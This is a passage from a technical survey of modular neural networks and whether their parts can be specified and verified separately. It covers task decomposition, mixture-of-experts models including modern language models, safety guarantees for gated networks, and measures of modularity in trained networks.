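|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 42.6% | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| Modular, random start | 45.3% | 45.7% | 34.7% |
| Modular, with the rule | 49.9% | 50.5% | 34.7% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The rule improved accuracy by nearly five percentage points over the ordinary modular network on clean images, but the advantage had disappeared at noise level 3. Accuracy was low throughout, partly because the networks did not use the two-dimensional layout of the images. The researchers also gave all the modules identical weights, which builds in the knowledge that the task consists of one job repeated six times. In their experiments, the amount of data needed still grew with the size of the input, contrary to the theory, which they blame on the difficulty of training modular networks.

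Another approach is to let modules compete for training examples, so that each specialises in the ones it handles best. There is probably no quick general test of whether a proposed division can work. Lin and Vitter studied the problem of deciding whether some setting of the free units in a modular architecture would reproduce a given network's function. They showed that it is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that most researchers believe contains harder problems than NP does. They also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a threshold network ever outputs anything other than 0. This verification result appeared 26 years before the corresponding one for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) cites recent work in which the learnability of functions built from simpler ones is still an open question.

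### When the modules get no feedback of their own

Even knowing how a task divides into parts may not help if the training data contain only the final answers. Caulfield and Seshia give the example of a car whose headlights and motor controls work independently. A good drive shows that both parts worked, but a crash doesn't show which part failed, so the learner for each part can't determine whether that part needs to change.

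They measured how much this matters when a learner can ask questions. A membership query asks whether one example belongs to the concept. An equivalence query proposes a complete concept, and the reply is either "correct" or an example on which the proposal is wrong. A subset query asks whether everything in the proposed concept belongs to the true one, and a superset query asks the reverse. Suppose there are five independent parts, and learning each one separately would take ten questions, or 50 in all. The table gives the approximate worst-case number of questions when every question has to be about the whole.

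| Type of question | Questions about the whole | With one positive example and membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| Superset | 50 | 50 |
| Membership | 100,000 | 50 |
| Equivalence or subset | $10^{35}$ | 50, plus up to 150 membership queries |

Learning from superset queries is efficient because the counterexample to a wrong proposal is always a positive example, and every component of a positive example is correct. The learner can therefore see which part of its proposal wrongly excludes a component. With equivalence or subset queries, the counterexample can be negative, and any of the five parts might be the reason. The learner may have to pursue all five possibilities, then five more for each of those, and so on.

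A single positive example solves the problem because it provides a control. The learner replaces one component of the positive example with the corresponding component of the negative example and asks whether the result still belongs to the concept. If it doesn't, that component is faulty. By replacing several components at once, the learner can halve the number of possibly faulty components with each question and find a faulty one among five in at most three questions.

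Neural networks usually learn from a fixed set of labelled examples rather than by making queries. Caulfield and Seshia show that the number of examples needed for the whole is then not much more than the sum for the parts. But their method may have to try many ways of working out which parts account for the negative examples, and the computation grows exponentially with the complexity of the parts' concepts. Membership queries also remove this extra computation. For a trained system, a membership query would mean constructing a new test case, such as repeating a successful drive with only the headlights changed.

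Intermediate training targets (correct answers for the modules' subtasks) avoid the problem of working out which module caused an error. Their value is clearest for parity, a task in which the network receives $d$ on/off inputs, of which an unknown half matter, and must determine whether an odd or even number of those are on. A network that has identified all the relevant inputs except one is still right only half the time, because the missing input reverses the correct answer in half the cases. Training by small adjustments therefore gets almost no signal that the network is close to the solution.

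In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) add targets for the parity of each pair of relevant inputs, then of each group of four, and so on, so that every step combines only two values. They prove that with these targets a simple recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, learns the task in a number of training steps polynomial in $d$. Without them, gradient-based training is known to be inefficient.

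Ordinary algebra can find the relevant inputs for parity from error-free examples, so parity alone doesn't show that every method needs intermediate targets. To show this, Wies and colleagues rely on standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. If these hold, a network can learn certain tasks efficiently with intermediate targets, but without them every efficient method does barely better than guessing on those tasks. They also cite an experiment in which language models added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy after training on the intermediate calculations, compared with about 35% without them.

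Engineers can also use the targets to estimate how well the finished chain will work. Wies and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error probabilities, each measured on correct inputs. A chain of 100 steps that each fail 0.1% of the time is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time. This limits the average error but doesn't guarantee a correct answer for every input. Training the parts separately can also result in somewhat worse performance than training them together.

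How much data the targets save depends on the task. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied computations that apply the same unknown rule $T$ times, adding one symbol each time, as a language model adds tokens. If the training data include every symbol and the set of possible rules is not too rich, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with $T$. If the data contain only the last symbol, the number can grow in proportion to $T$, not at all, or at almost any rate in between. Learning from final answers can also be computationally hard even when each step is easy to learn, according to a result by Joshi and colleagues cited in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026).

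Failed experiments can make intermediate targets seem more necessary than they are. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, reported simple experiments in which end-to-end training of modular designs was inefficient or broke down completely. But the Pentomino task, which involves recognising shapes in an image, also seemed to need intermediate labels at first, because ordinary networks reached only 50% accuracy. *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that newer training methods solved it completely without them. Failures like these may be due to the training methods of the time, whereas the results of Wies and colleagues on efficient learning would hold for any method if their assumptions are correct.

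Even when end-to-end training succeeds, the modules may not compute what their designer intended. In experiments in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), modules learned the component functions of artificial tasks, but only up to a scaling factor. The scaling doesn't harm the final answer, because later layers can undo it, but an engineer would have to work out the factor before writing a specification for the module.

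A more serious problem is that wrong steps can produce right answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies language models that learn only from whether their final answer is correct. In the paper's simplified model, training makes a choice at a given step more likely if it raises the chance of a correct final answer, and less likely if it lowers that chance. When the right choices have a clear enough advantage, training finds the correct sequence in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the sequence's length.

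Training can also work against the right choice. Suppose a task has two steps, the final answer is correct if both are right or both are wrong, because the two errors cancel out, and the model initially gets the second step wrong 90% of the time. A right first step then leads to a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong first step 90% of the time, so training favours the wrong one. The model can end up with perfect answers and two wrong steps. Both steps would then fail their separate specifications, even though the system as a whole met its own.

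## Who divides the task: designers, class labels or competition between modules

An engineer can check a module against its own specification only if somebody can say what the module's subtask is, which depends on how the task was divided. Lu and Ito (1999), in *Task Decomposition and Module Combination Based on Class Relations*, distinguish between subtasks chosen by a designer, subtasks determined by the class labels in the training data, and subtasks that emerge during training. A designer must know a lot about the problem to choose the subtasks. Dividing the task through training doesn't require that knowledge, but the resulting subtasks may have no simple description.

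Most of the networks below give every module the same input, so they don't meet the strict definition of modularity credited to Osherson, Weinstein and Stob.

### Division by a designer

Control engineers sometimes divide a task by hand through gain scheduling. If they know how a machine behaves under different conditions, they can write a separate control law for each, such as one for light loads and one for heavy loads, and switch between them. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* (1990), Jacobs and Jordan describe gain scheduling as a model for their own work. Hampshire and Waibel did something similar with neural networks in 1989, according to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). They chose the subtasks in advance and trained each expert separately on one of them.

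To train a module this way, the designer has to decide which examples belong to the subtask and which answers are right. The module therefore starts with something close to a contract. For example, a light-load controller assumes that the load is light and should then guarantee a certain accuracy. The method fails when nobody knows a good way to divide the task.

### Division by class labels

Dividing a task by class labels requires no insight into the problem. The older method trains one module per class to distinguish that class from all the others. Each module needs the whole training set, in which its own class is heavily outnumbered. Lu and Ito instead train one module for each pair of classes and leave out the examples of every other class. With $K$ classes this takes $K(K-1)/2$ modules, or 45 for ten classes. If there are 1,000 examples per class, each module learns from 2,000 balanced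 examples instead of 10,000 unbalanced ones. The total number of training examples across all modules is almost the same (90,000 against 100,000), but each job is much smaller and all 45 can run at the same time.

Fixed rules then combine the modules, with no further training. Let $M_{ij}$ be the module for classes $i$ and $j$, which should output a number near 1 for class $i$ and near 0 for class $j$. The first rule, INV, turns a module round: $M_{ji} = 1 - M_{ij}$, so the same module works for both classes. The second rule, MIN, gives each class the lowest output among the modules that compare it with another class:

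$$\text{score}_i(x) = \min_{j \neq i} M_{ij}(x).$$

Suppose the classes are cats, dogs and ships, and the input is a picture of a dog. The cat–dog module correctly outputs 0.1 for "cat", and the dog–ship module correctly outputs 0.9 for "dog". The cat–ship module was not trained on dogs, so its output is arbitrary, say 0.7 for "cat". The score for "cat" is the lower of 0.1 and 0.7, which is 0.1. "Dog" gets the lower of 0.9 and 0.9, which is 0.9, and "ship" gets the lower of 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.1. The arbitrary output doesn't affect the answer, because the cat–dog module keeps the score for "cat" low.

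Lu and Ito don't discuss verification, but their rule suits it well. With ten classes, proving that a picture of a dog keeps its label under small changes only requires verifying the nine modules that compare dogs with another class. If each of them stays above 0.5 in favour of "dog" for every altered picture, the score for "dog" is above 0.5. Every other class scores below 0.5, because its minimum includes the inverted output of one of these nine modules. The other 36 modules can output anything. The integrating unit needs no separate proof, and each of the nine proofs covers one small network. The condition is a little stricter than necessary, since "dog" could also win with a score of 0.4 if the other scores were lower.

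If two classes are still hard to separate, Lu and Ito divide the examples of each class into groups and train a module for each pair of groups. MIN combines the modules that share a group of positive examples, and a third rule, MAX, takes the highest of the MIN results. Their smallest example is the "exclusive or" task, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. No single threshold unit can do this, but one can separate any one positive example from any one negative example, so four units are enough, one for each pair. For the input (0, 0), each MIN includes a unit trained to output 0, so both minimums are 0 and the maximum is 0. For (0, 1), both units trained with (0, 1) as their positive example output 1, so their minimum is 1 and the maximum is 1.

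In principle, engineers could reduce any two-class task to pairs of single examples in this way, and training would always succeed. But 1,000 examples in each class would require a million modules, and success on the training examples is weak evidence of success on new inputs. The grouping of the examples matters too. One of Lu and Ito's tests uses 194 points on two interlocking spirals, and the network has to identify which spiral a point is on. Modules generalised better when each group came from a strip of the plane than when the groups were random, probably because random groups break up the shape of the spirals.

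The main benefit was faster training. Lu and Ito's earlier paper, *Task Decomposition Based on Class Relations*, reported that 21 modules for seven kinds of image region took about a 45th of the training time of a single network, and that six modules for four kinds of vehicle took about a 30th. Accuracy on test data hardly changed. On image regions it was 90.8% for the modules and 91.2% for the single network, and on vehicles it was 73.1% for the modules and 72.3% for the single network.

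A test with data from the Space Shuttle is less informative, although its results look more dramatic. The 90 modules got nearly all of the 43,500 training examples right, while single networks of six different sizes got none right. A network that always chose the largest class would have got about 78% right. Training must have failed completely, or the networks' outputs never came close enough to the target values to count as correct. Either way, the result doesn't show how well a properly trained single network would do.

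### Experts that compete for examples

Jacobs and Jordan wanted a network to find the division itself. Their network has $n$ experts and a gating network. The gating network computes a score $s_i$ for each expert and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. If $y_i$ is the output of expert $i$, the output of the whole network is the weighted average

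$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, y_i.$$

Jacobs and colleagues explain why the obvious way to train this network, reducing the squared difference between $y$ and the correct answer $y^*$, doesn't produce specialists. Suppose the correct answer is 10, two experts output 8 and 12, and each has a weight of one half. The average is exactly right, so training changes nothing, although both experts are wrong and neither would meet a specification that requires the correct answer. Each expert learns to cancel the errors of the others, and the network tends to use many experts for every example.

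A better objective judges each expert's answer separately. Training maximises

$$\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, e^{-\|y^* - y_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets how large an error counts as large for expert $i$. This is the log-probability of the correct answer if the network picks one expert at random, with the weights as probabilities, and the answer is that expert's output plus some random noise. Each expert then learns from an example in proportion to its share of the sum.

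For example, suppose two experts have equal weights, $\sigma_i = 1$, and their errors are 1 and 3. Their terms in the sum are in the ratio $e^{-0.5}$ to $e^{-4.5}$, so the better expert's share is 98%. It receives nearly all of the correction, and the gating network shifts its weight towards 98%, so its share is even larger next time. A small initial lead on one kind of example therefore grows until a single expert handles nearly all examples of that kind.

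Jacobs and Jordan tested the design on two tasks. In the first, one of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and the network had to identify either the object ("what") or its location ("where"). Two of the three experts had a hidden layer. The third had none, but the "where" task is simple enough to learn without one. In every simulation, the third expert learned "where" and one of the other two learned "what". In the second task, a simulated robot arm with two joints had to follow a set path while carrying different loads. A modular network with six experts learned much faster than a single network, and different experts came to handle light, medium and heavy loads.

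The gating network's inputs made its job much easier in both tests. In the vision task its only input was a label identifying the question to answer, and in the robot task its only input was the identity of the load. It had to learn which loads were alike, but it didn't have to recognise a load from the arm's movements.

The 1991 experiment was harder because the gating network received the same inputs as the experts, two resonance frequencies from recordings of 75 people saying four vowels. Two of the vowels are made at the front of the mouth and two further back, and the vowels within each pair are easy to confuse. Each expert could only draw one straight line through the data. Some experts learned to tell the two front vowels apart, and others the two back vowels. The mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks, and all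 of them got 90% of the test examples right. *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, a later re-run by cybertronai, found the same division into front and back vowels, but did not find that the mixtures learned twice as fast.

In every simulation with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with weights of practically zero. An engineer who proved that these weights stay negligible could delete the unused experts before verifying the network.

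The gating network's input also affects the division. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used recordings of ten vowels. When the gating network received only the resonance frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity instead, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children, but several experts shared the women, none handling more than 43% of them. "The expert for men" is a fair description of the first expert but would be a poor specification, because that expert also handled 18% of the women.

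The mixtures in this experiment also generalised better than single networks. With the resonance frequencies alone, the mixtures misclassified 15.1% of new speakers' vowels and the single networks 23.3%. With added information about the type of speaker and the range of the voice, the error rates fell to 6.2% and 16.1%. Part of the second gap may come from the training method. Nowlan and Hinton trained three experts first, then copied them and specialised the copies, and they found no good way to do the same with a single network.

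### Experts in language models

Many of today's large language models are also called mixtures of experts, but their experts are small networks inside a layer, whereas each expert in the 1991 networks produced a complete answer. Each layer has its own set of experts. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the gating network (usually called a router) computes one score per expert from the hidden state, and only the experts with the highest scores run. The layer then adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the hidden state.

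Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their modules for each input, mainly to save computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that these models can work with only 2–15% of their parameters per input. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and runs eight of them for each token. This allows about 1.4 trillion different selections in every layer, which makes verification difficult if each selection has to be considered separately.

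The training also differs. The model learns from errors in its next-token predictions, which depend on the experts' combined output. Experts in the same layer can therefore compensate for each other's errors, which the 1991 objective was meant to prevent. Developers also usually reward the router for using all the experts about equally. Lasy and colleagues argue that this can work against specialisation by subject. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use them equally.

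Researchers disagree about whether these experts have subtasks that a person could name. There is good evidence that routers respond to meaning. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that contain the same word. In every model studied, the router chose fewer experts in common when the word had different senses in the two sentences than when it had the same sense.

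Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, go further and conclude that experts have narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. For each of several hundred experts, they gave a language model the 20 passages in which the expert had its largest effect and asked for a one-sentence description. They then had a second model use the description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

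Other studies found much less specialization by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions from nine subject areas. In the layers they highlight, a group of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the total weight across subjects. When they switched off such a group in a single layer of one model, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, but they didn't switch off other experts for comparison. By default, they measured the weights at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice question, that token may be much the same in every subject, so the study could understate how much the weights depend on the subject.

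Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, avoided that difficulty by using long solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models. They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts each solution used most. These experts overlapped by only about 60% when two models had solved the same problem, no more than when one model had solved different problems. Which model wrote a solution mattered about as much as which problem it solved. They attribute this to the simplicity of the router, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. Similar hidden states therefore lead to similar choices of experts, and hidden states reflect much more than the subject.

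Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. For a given expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. The actual average was about 11 in both models they tested. An expert's work is therefore more coherent than chance, but closer to a collection of unrelated small jobs than to one subtask.

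This doesn't necessarily contradict Herbst and colleagues, even though both teams studied the open model OLMoE. An expert might have one strong effect, which shows up in its top 20 passages, and many weaker ones, which also influence when the router chooses it.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that experts are the wrong parts to look at. They ranked the individual units inside the experts by how much each contributes to text of a given kind, such as medicine or code, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these units, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. The units that mattered for only one kind of text were concentrated in some experts, but those experts also contained units for other kinds. These models do specialise by subject, but the specialisation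 doesn't follow the boundaries between experts.

Even an accurate label would fall far short of a specification. "Closes brackets in LaTeX" describes when an expert is active and roughly what it does, but not which numbers it may add to the hidden state. A label that scores 0.9 can also have exceptions. Herbst and colleagues advise against using such labels alone as a safety guarantee.

### What can be proved about a gated network

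Some guarantees about the experts also hold for the whole network whatever the gating network does, as in the earlier example of experts whose outputs all lie between 0 and 10. If every expert's output always lies in the same convex safe set, the network's output does too. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely inside it. A range of numbers and a solid ball are convex, but a ring is not. Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the weighted average of two experts' outputs lies on the line between them, and therefore in the set. The weighted average of three lies on a line between the third output and a weighted average of the first two, so it is in the set too, and the same argument extends to any number of experts.

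This also applies beyond simple ranges. In image classification, for example, the set of all score lists in which "cat" has the highest score is convex. If every expert ranks "cat" first for every slightly altered version of a picture, the whole network does too. A verifier can therefore check the experts one at a time and ignore the gating network.

The guarantee requires the weights to add up to 1, and in some modern designs they don't. In the standard layer that Lasy and colleagues describe, the router computes softmax weights for all the experts and then drops all but the highest, so the remaining weights add up to less than 1. If every expert's output lies between 8 and 10 and the remaining weights add up to 0.6, the result lies between 4.8 and 6, outside the safe range. The guarantee still holds if the safe set also contains zero, because dropping an expert is equivalent to replacing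 its output with zero. The image example is safe too, since multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. For language models, the harder problem is that nobody knows which hidden states are safe.

The argument also requires every expert to be safe on every input. Competition tends to produce experts that do not meet this condition, and the more they specialise, the less likely they are to meet it. For example, the vowel expert that separates the two front vowels cannot be expected to classify the back ones correctly.

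If each expert is safe only on its own region of inputs, the gating network needs a contract too. Suppose a robot controller's output has to be within 1 unit of the correct value. For light loads, the light-load expert is always within 0.5, but the heavy-load expert can be wrong by up to 20. If the heavy-load expert's weight never exceeds 2% for light loads, the error of the weighted average is at most 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.89, which is within the limit. The gating network's contract is therefore to keep that weight at or below 2% for every light load. With two experts, the light-load score has to exceed the heavy-load score by at least 3.9. Verifiers already make this kind of comparison when they check that a classifier's score for "cat" stays higher than its score for "dog".

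In Jacobs and Jordan's robot experiment, the proof about the gating network would be trivial, because its only input was the identity of the load. An engineer could list the weights for every load and check them. If the gating network had to estimate the load from continuous sensor readings, its weights would change smoothly, and somewhere between light and heavy loads both experts would have a weight of one half. Both would have to be nearly right there, so their contracts would have to overlap, not just meet at the boundary.

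If the safe set is not convex, the average can be unsafe even when every expert is safe on every input. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle and has to steer at least 10 degrees left or right to miss it. One expert always steers 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right. Either expert alone would avoid the obstacle, but with equal weights the average is zero and the car hits it. The same happens whenever both weights are between one third and two thirds, because the average angle is then less than 10 degrees. Here a verifier would have to prove that the gating network always gives one expert at least two thirds of the weight.

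That may be hardest to ensure in unfamiliar situations. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers in language models gave less decisive weights when words were shuffled or reversed. If the gating network in a car behaved the same way, it would be most likely to average the two experts' outputs in scenes unlike its training data.

Selecting one expert instead of averaging solves this problem for a single decision, whatever the shape of the safe set. Jacobs and colleagues describe their network as having a selector that picks one expert at random according to the weights, although they used a weighted average to score the vowel test. But if a car's selector chose again several times a second, it could alternate between left and right and drive the car almost straight into the obstacle. Every steering command would meet the specification, because it covers single commands when it should cover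 the car's path.

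## Whether ordinary trained networks contain modules, and whether modules are easier to understand

In the earlier examples, designers built the modules as separate networks, or at least as separate experts. Designers of ordinary networks usually connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so any modules would have to form during training. If they did, engineers could look for them afterwards and verify them one at a time. Researchers who have looked for them use "module" in two senses, and a network can have modules in one sense but not the other.

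### Structure and function

A network has structural modularity if its units fall into groups with many or strong connections inside each group and few or weak ones between groups. Anyone with the weights can measure this without running the network. Functional modularity means that a distinct group of units or weights carries out a distinct subtask, and establishing that requires running the network. Separate verification needs both kinds of modularity. The groups must exchange little, so that the interface each contract covers is small, and each group must have its own subtask for the contract to guarantee.

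Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether structure brings function with it. Their network has two groups of 100 units, and each group sees one handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. An ideal division of labour is easy to describe: each group recognises its own digit and tells the other group only whether it is odd or even. They varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist, and measured structural modularity with a standard quantity called Q. This is the share of all connections that lie within groups, minus the share that random wiring would put there. For two equal groups with every internal connection present, it is

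$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which is 0 when every possible connection between the groups exists and 0.5 when none does.

They measured specialisation in three ways. In one, they froze the trained network, retrained only the final output weights of one group, and tested how well that group could then name each digit. By this measure and one other, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the groups remain in each direction. The third began to rise earlier, but not by much until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, where about 18% of the connections between the groups exist, there was little or no specialisation, although most researchers would call such a network quite modular.

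In a follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found the same pattern with groups of 25 units and looked for what else specialisation requires. Specialisation was stronger when the groups were small and had few connections between them, and when the two digits varied independently. When both groups received both digits, they specialised mainly if neither group alone was large enough to recognise both. Specialisation also changed as the network processed a single input and information passed between the groups. A contract for one group might therefore need to include the processing step at which it applies.

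A network can also separate subtasks without separating its units into groups. Several subtasks can pass signals through the same unit while each uses its own weights, and a method that sorts units into groups would miss this division. In the mixture-of-experts models that Zhou and colleagues studied, the units that mattered for medicine or code similarly didn't follow the boundaries between experts.

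### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in ordinary image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with units as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. (In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the points were whole filter channels.) A standard clustering algorithm then divided the points into 12 groups, $X_1$ to $X_{12}$, and they scored the division by its normalised cut:

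$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total link strength of each unit in the group, summed over all its units. If a group has a volume of 20 and the links leaving it have a total strength of 2, it contributes 0.1 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of link strength that leaves a group, so a low value means clear clusters.

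A network with a few large weights and many small ones will have some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 or 100 times, and clustered the shuffled networks too. The table gives some of their results, converted to the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group. In the pruned network, they had removed 90% of the weights during training. Dropout means switching off random units during training.

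| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Handwritten digits, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 (photographs) | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The trained networks had clearer clusters than nearly all of their shuffled versions, so the differences, though small, are very unlikely to be due to chance. Inception-V3 has the clearest clusters in the table, but shuffling its weights hardly changes the figure, so most of its clustering must come from its architecture. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". After pruning, small convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

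Some evidence suggests that clusters reflect the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one task, the answer was the last digit of the sum, so the network had to recognise both digits. After pruning, the share of connection weight leaving a group was 6 percentage points lower in the trained networks than in networks with shuffled weights. The difference was only 1 point when the two digits were always the same. However, networks that memorised random labels for random images also developed clusters, about as clear as those from real digits, so a cluster doesn't need to have a function that anyone could describe.

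One can test whether a cluster has a function by removing it and seeing what the network does worse. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) did this in language models with clusters of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It switched off heads that tend to be active together and compared the damage with that from switching off random sets of the same size. In Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the drop in the correct token's score was over 50 standard deviations larger than with random sets, but the difference in the usual measure of prediction error was only 1.95 standard deviations. In a mixture-of-experts model the effect went in the wrong direction, so that cluster was not a working unit.

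### Masks that isolate a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from function instead. They train a network on its full task and freeze the weights. Next they choose a subtask, such as the additions in a network that both adds and multiplies, and look for the smallest set of weights that still performs it. Each weight gets a score $l_i$ and stays in the network with probability

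$$\sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}},$$

which starts at 0.9. At every training step a random draw keeps or removes each weight, and the reduced network attempts examples of the subtask. Training then changes the scores, never the weights, to reduce the errors. A keep-or-remove choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method computes each change as if the choice had been a smooth function of the score. A penalty pushes all the scores down, so that only weights the subtask needs keep a high one. At the end, the weights with a probability above 0.5 form the module for that subtask. The resulting list of which weights to keep is called a mask.

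The mask can only keep or remove weights, because a mask that could also rescale them might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. If the penalty is too weak, unneeded weights stay in and modules seem to overlap more than they do, and if it is too strong, the mask removes weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

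They tested two properties expected of a well-designed modular program. One is that different functions use different weights. They trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated the operation. With only the weights in the addition mask, an ordinary layered network got 100% of additions and 0% of multiplications right. With only those weights removed, it got 13% of additions and 69% of multiplications right. But removing the multiplication weights left only 20% of additions correct. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, including many that addition needed. The layered network had specialised, but not enough for an engineer to change one operation safely without checking the other. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps,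 removing either set of weights ruined both operations.

The other property is reuse, meaning that the same function uses the same weights wherever it occurs. In this test, the network received four numbers and had to output $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. A programmer would write one adder and call it twice, but the network learned addition separately for each sum. The mask for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the second, which is chance level. Removing its weights cut accuracy on the first sum to 20% but left the second at 94%.

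An ordinary layered network can't use the same weights for two sums at once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other. LSTMs, which could have done the sums one after the other, didn't share weights either. To check the method, they edited a network so that its hidden layers received the same input for either pair, and the masks then overlapped almost completely. They suggest that reuse is rare because the weights that carry values to a shared adder also change how those values are represented. Verifying such a network would take two proofs, one for each adder, where a designed network would need only one. The adders are nearly independent, though, so an engineer could at least check them separately.

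A harder test of reuse used SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates simple commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Other verbs still appeared in combinations, so the subset illustrated every rule. If the networks had learned a general rule for "twice", the masks should have kept the weights for it. Instead, accuracy on combinations with "jump" dropped sharply, so the networks had weights for particular combinations. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "jump". A transformer trained on school mathematics similarly lost accuracy on hard problems when its mask was trained on easy problems that follow the same rules.

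One objection is that a mask can find a useful subnetwork even in a network with random weights, so masking might create the function it seems to reveal. Béna and Goodman, who used a version of the method, checked that masks worked much better on trained networks than on random ones. Csordás and colleagues masked only the first or the last layers and found that the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones, as they should if masking had not changed the computation, except in one network that was far larger than its task required.

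In image classifiers, the same method found weights that mattered for only one class. Removing them made accuracy on that class collapse but hardly affected the others, which suggests that a classifier could be divided into one module per class.

These results suggest that ordinary networks are only partly modular. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* suggests this is because, even for a modular problem, modular solutions are a vanishingly small share of all the solutions that training could find. Something therefore has to push training towards them.

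### Training for modularity

The easiest way to encourage modules is to adjust the weights before training. Filan and colleagues assigned units to ten random groups, weakened the initial weights between groups by 40% and strengthened those within groups. After training and pruning, the share of connection strength leaving a group was 48% in their networks trained on digits, compared with 74% with ordinary initial weights, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. This had a much smaller effect in convolutional networks. They also tried a training penalty that directly encourages clusters, on a smaller network with three hidden layers of 64 units. With pruning, the penalty reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%.

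Noise can have a similar effect. The Poisson noise paper found that noise that grows with a unit's activity leads networks to learn modular solutions to modular problems. With little training data, these networks generalised far better to unfamiliar inputs than fully connected ones.

None of this makes the modules understandable. As *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* points out, work on modular networks had mostly measured performance and left interpretability as an assumption. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, made it the aim. Their brain-inspired modular training places every unit at a point in space and adds a cost for long connections, as in a brain, where long nerve fibres take up space and energy. In simplified form, training minimises

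$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}|,$$

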